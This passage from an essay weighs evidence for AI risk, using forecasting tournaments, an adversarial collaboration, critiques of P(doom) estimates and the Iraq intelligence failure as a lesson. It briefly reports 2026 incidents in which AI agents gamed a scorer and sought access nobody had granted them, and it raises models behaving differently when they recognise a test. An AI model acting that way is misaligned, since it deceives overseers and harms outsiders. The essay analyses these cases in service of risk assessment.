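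Companies' reassuring findings deserve more suspicion than their admissions of problems. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has an interest in reporting that its models are improving. It also said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately. An outside review can help, but only if the reviewers see enough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

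The most credible reassurance came from METR and Redwood, which had little motive to offer it because both exist largely out of concern about AI risk. Their investigators reported that OpenAI's agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, and that most of the trickery was aimed at the scorer. They also found an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and declined to take part.

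### Worried and sceptical forecasters

In the Berkeley Earth project, a scientist who doubted the temperature record examined the data himself. The nearest equivalent for AI risk is a pair of forecasting projects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the first, a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. The two groups disagreed about lesser disasters as well as extinction. AI specialists put the probability of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 percent, while superforecasters put it at about 2 percent.

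The second project was the eight-week debate described earlier, which ran in April and May 2023. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31.

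The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said they changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. The groups understood each other well enough to summarise each other's arguments, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

At the end, the worried group's odds of catastrophe were still about 200 times the sceptics' odds. A sceptic would need about a dozen pieces of evidence with independent errors, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 like the invented one above, to reach 20 percent.

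The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would have very bad effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. But the worried group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected that in 2450.

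Some of the disagreement came from where the two groups started. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. If an argument for disaster has five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. But the worried group argued that survival also requires many things to go right. If it depends on five precautions all working, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is also about 33 percent, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which description fits AI.

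The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. The sceptics said real demonstrations of danger would influence them more than theory. The 2026 incidents are demonstrations of a sort, but they involved cheating on an exercise, which falls well short of surviving without human help.

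Both groups also considered it highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds. This suggests that they take some of their opinions from colleagues, though not necessarily blindly.

Small changes of opinion are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Muller's doubts about the temperature record were easier to resolve because he could download the readings and redo the calculation.

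### Forecasts that came true and forecasts that failed

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four tests of that progress, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters had given them 9.7 percent. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. The olympiad sets new problems every year, so the systems could not have memorised the answers, a common worry about older tests.

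The people who foresaw the progress in AI are not necessarily more reliable about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and that accuracy was unrelated to views on long-term risk. The four AI questions are also closer to one test than to four, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all the results.

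Well-known individuals have mixed forecasting records. In late 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025, while the less pessimistic Christiano gave about 8 percent. AI did win one, which favors Yudkowsky by about two to one and is modest evidence in his favor. In 1999, when he was about 20 and looked forward to superhuman AI, he guessed that it would arrive around 2020 and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015.

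OpenAI also raised an alarm that seems to have been excessive. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The sceptics have also made mistakes. LeCun said in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, made more accurate predictions for 2024. He expected several models about as good as the best existing one, a price war, and no reliable way to stop models from producing made-up information. But Marcus also favors strict regulation of AI,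 so his accurate predictions about capabilities don't necessarily support scepticism about risk.

Some people who worry about AI say the 2026 incidents were predicted. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking system would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, because both help with nearly any goal. The blogger thezvi (2026) described OpenAI's incident as "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

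The incident does broadly match the prediction. The agents had a mundane goal, and they pursued it by seeking information and access that nobody had offered them. But a LessWrong editor who also saw the incident as a prediction come true admitted to not having accurately forecast details such as how the agents would reason. Hansen's group, by contrast, predicted roughly how much Pinatubo would cool the world and when. A prediction that some AI system will someday misbehave could easily come true even if the risk of catastrophe were slight.

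LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligent machines would not seek dominance unless people built in the drive. The incidents are consistent with that claim, but they show that an agent can attack outsiders without a drive to dominate, since these agents were pursuing a good score.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

An exact probability of extinction is the hardest claim to test, because nobody would be left to record an extinction and a few years of survival are only weak evidence against the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction within a decade is 10 percent, close to Hubinger's estimate, and the risk is spread evenly over the years. The chance of surviving the next three years would be about 97 percent, while someone who sees practically no risk would put it at practically 100 percent. Three uneventful years would therefore favor the skeptic by a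 likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the usual way to judge forecasters, setting a deadline and waiting, is unsatisfactory for AI risk. He quotes Hinton, who called a P(doom) of 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI, because there is no record of similar events and no tested theory from which to calculate it. By contrast, an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids partly from physics. This is a persuasive objection to treating an estimate such as 10 percent as a measurement. But a lack of good estimates does not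 make the risk small, and a government that ignores them still has to decide what to do.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against one, and how much is unknown. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen. Judging only from the sides you have seen, you would estimate a 1 in 3 chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as low as 1 in 6 or as high as 4 in 6.

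An estimate of 25 percent for extinction could likewise mean different things. One expert might assign 0.25 to evidence for extinction and 0.75 to evidence against it, leaving nothing unknown. Another might assign 0.001 and 0.003, and leave the remaining 0.996 as ignorance. Both would say 25 percent, because each gives the evidence against extinction three times the weight of the evidence for it, even though the second expert claims to know almost nothing.

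People's estimates of AI risk also refer to different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. It contrasts this with a 25 percent chance of extinction, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei had spoken of things going very badly, which could include much besides extinction. The institute now also publishes forecasts of smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, which should be easier to score.

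The four claims come out very differently against the kinds of evidence that met the older charges:

| Claim | Separate observations | Tests involving doubters | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current systems sometimes act against instructions | Incidents at several companies, the best documented in hacking tests | Companies confirmed failures of their own models | Right in outline, not in detail | Well supported |
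| Capabilities are growing fast | Gains on several tests, including new olympiad problems | Sceptical forecasters also expect powerful AI by 2100 | Both groups expected slower progress | Well supported so far; future pace uncertain |
| Loss of control is a serious possibility | Only indirect, from much less capable systems | Sceptics hardly moved after 80 hours | No decisive test yet | Open |
| A particular probability of extinction is right | None | Odds stayed about 200 times apart | Almost impossible to score | Not established |

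### Five questions for a herding charge

The disputes over tobacco, climate and vaccines suggest five questions to ask about any herding charge:

1. Has the critic shown the alleged mechanism at work, or only that it could work?
2. Does it explain why outsiders agree?
3. Is there a rival explanation for the evidence, and has anyone tested it?
4. Does the evidence persuade people who don't know which experts produced it?
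5. What result would each side accept as showing that it was wrong?

Sacks's charge that donors manufactured concern about AI is strong on the first question, since donors did pay for publicity and careers. It is weak on the second, because AI researchers gave similar estimates before most of the money arrived. On the third, critics can say that bad tests explain the incidents, but AISI's follow-up is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. The records of what the agents did are also persuasive regardless of who reports them, at least as evidence that current systems misbehave. On the fifth, Sacks could say what he would expect to happen if the donors withdrew. If he is right, concern should fade even among researchers who never took their money.

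The charge that AI safety researchers selected themselves is stronger. The Harvard audience showed such selection happening, and most outsiders do not share the high estimates that it would explain. The researchers' estimates may instead be higher because they know more. The 2023 collaboration partly tested this by giving sceptics time to study the arguments, and they were not persuaded. But superforecasters gave the olympiad result only a 2.3 percent chance, so their resistance may partly reflect a habit of expecting too little change.

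In that project, the worried group said they would worry less if years of progress passed without dangerous capabilities appearing, and the sceptics said they would worry more if METR found such capabilities. Even if the selection charge is right, it does not change what agents did in July 2026 or how quickly AI is improving.

### A consensus that failed

The older disputes cannot show how often herding charges are right, because smoking, climate and vaccines are all cases in which the consensus held up. Suppose critics had made 100 herding charges, and the experts were wrong in 30 of those cases. Someone who studied only the cases in which the experts were right would see 70 failed charges and no successful ones. To estimate the real rate, researchers would need a list of charges drawn up before anyone knew how the disputes would end.

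American intelligence on Iraq would belong on a list of expert consensuses that did not hold up. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies jointly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed "group think", among other failings. It found that analysts had assumed the weapons existed, treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive, and ignored or played down evidence against them.

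The five questions would have helped in 2002, though not all equally. The second might have misled people, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the agencies shared sources. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single Iraqi defector in Germany, known as Curveball, who later admitted he had made up his story.

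The third question would have been more useful. Most of the agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. They were the government's experts on uranium enrichment, so their dissent deserved more weight than the number of agencies on the other side.

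Perhaps the most important question is whether any evidence could count against the claim. Between November 2002 and March 2003, United Nations inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Some American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. By that reasoning, no inspection result could be evidence that the weapons didn't exist.

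People who worry about AI could make the same mistake if they treat bad behaviour in a test as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence that the model recognised the test. The suspicion is reasonable, and researchers can investigate it, for instance by checking whether a model behaves differently when the test is harder to recognise. But they should say in advance what result would reassure them.
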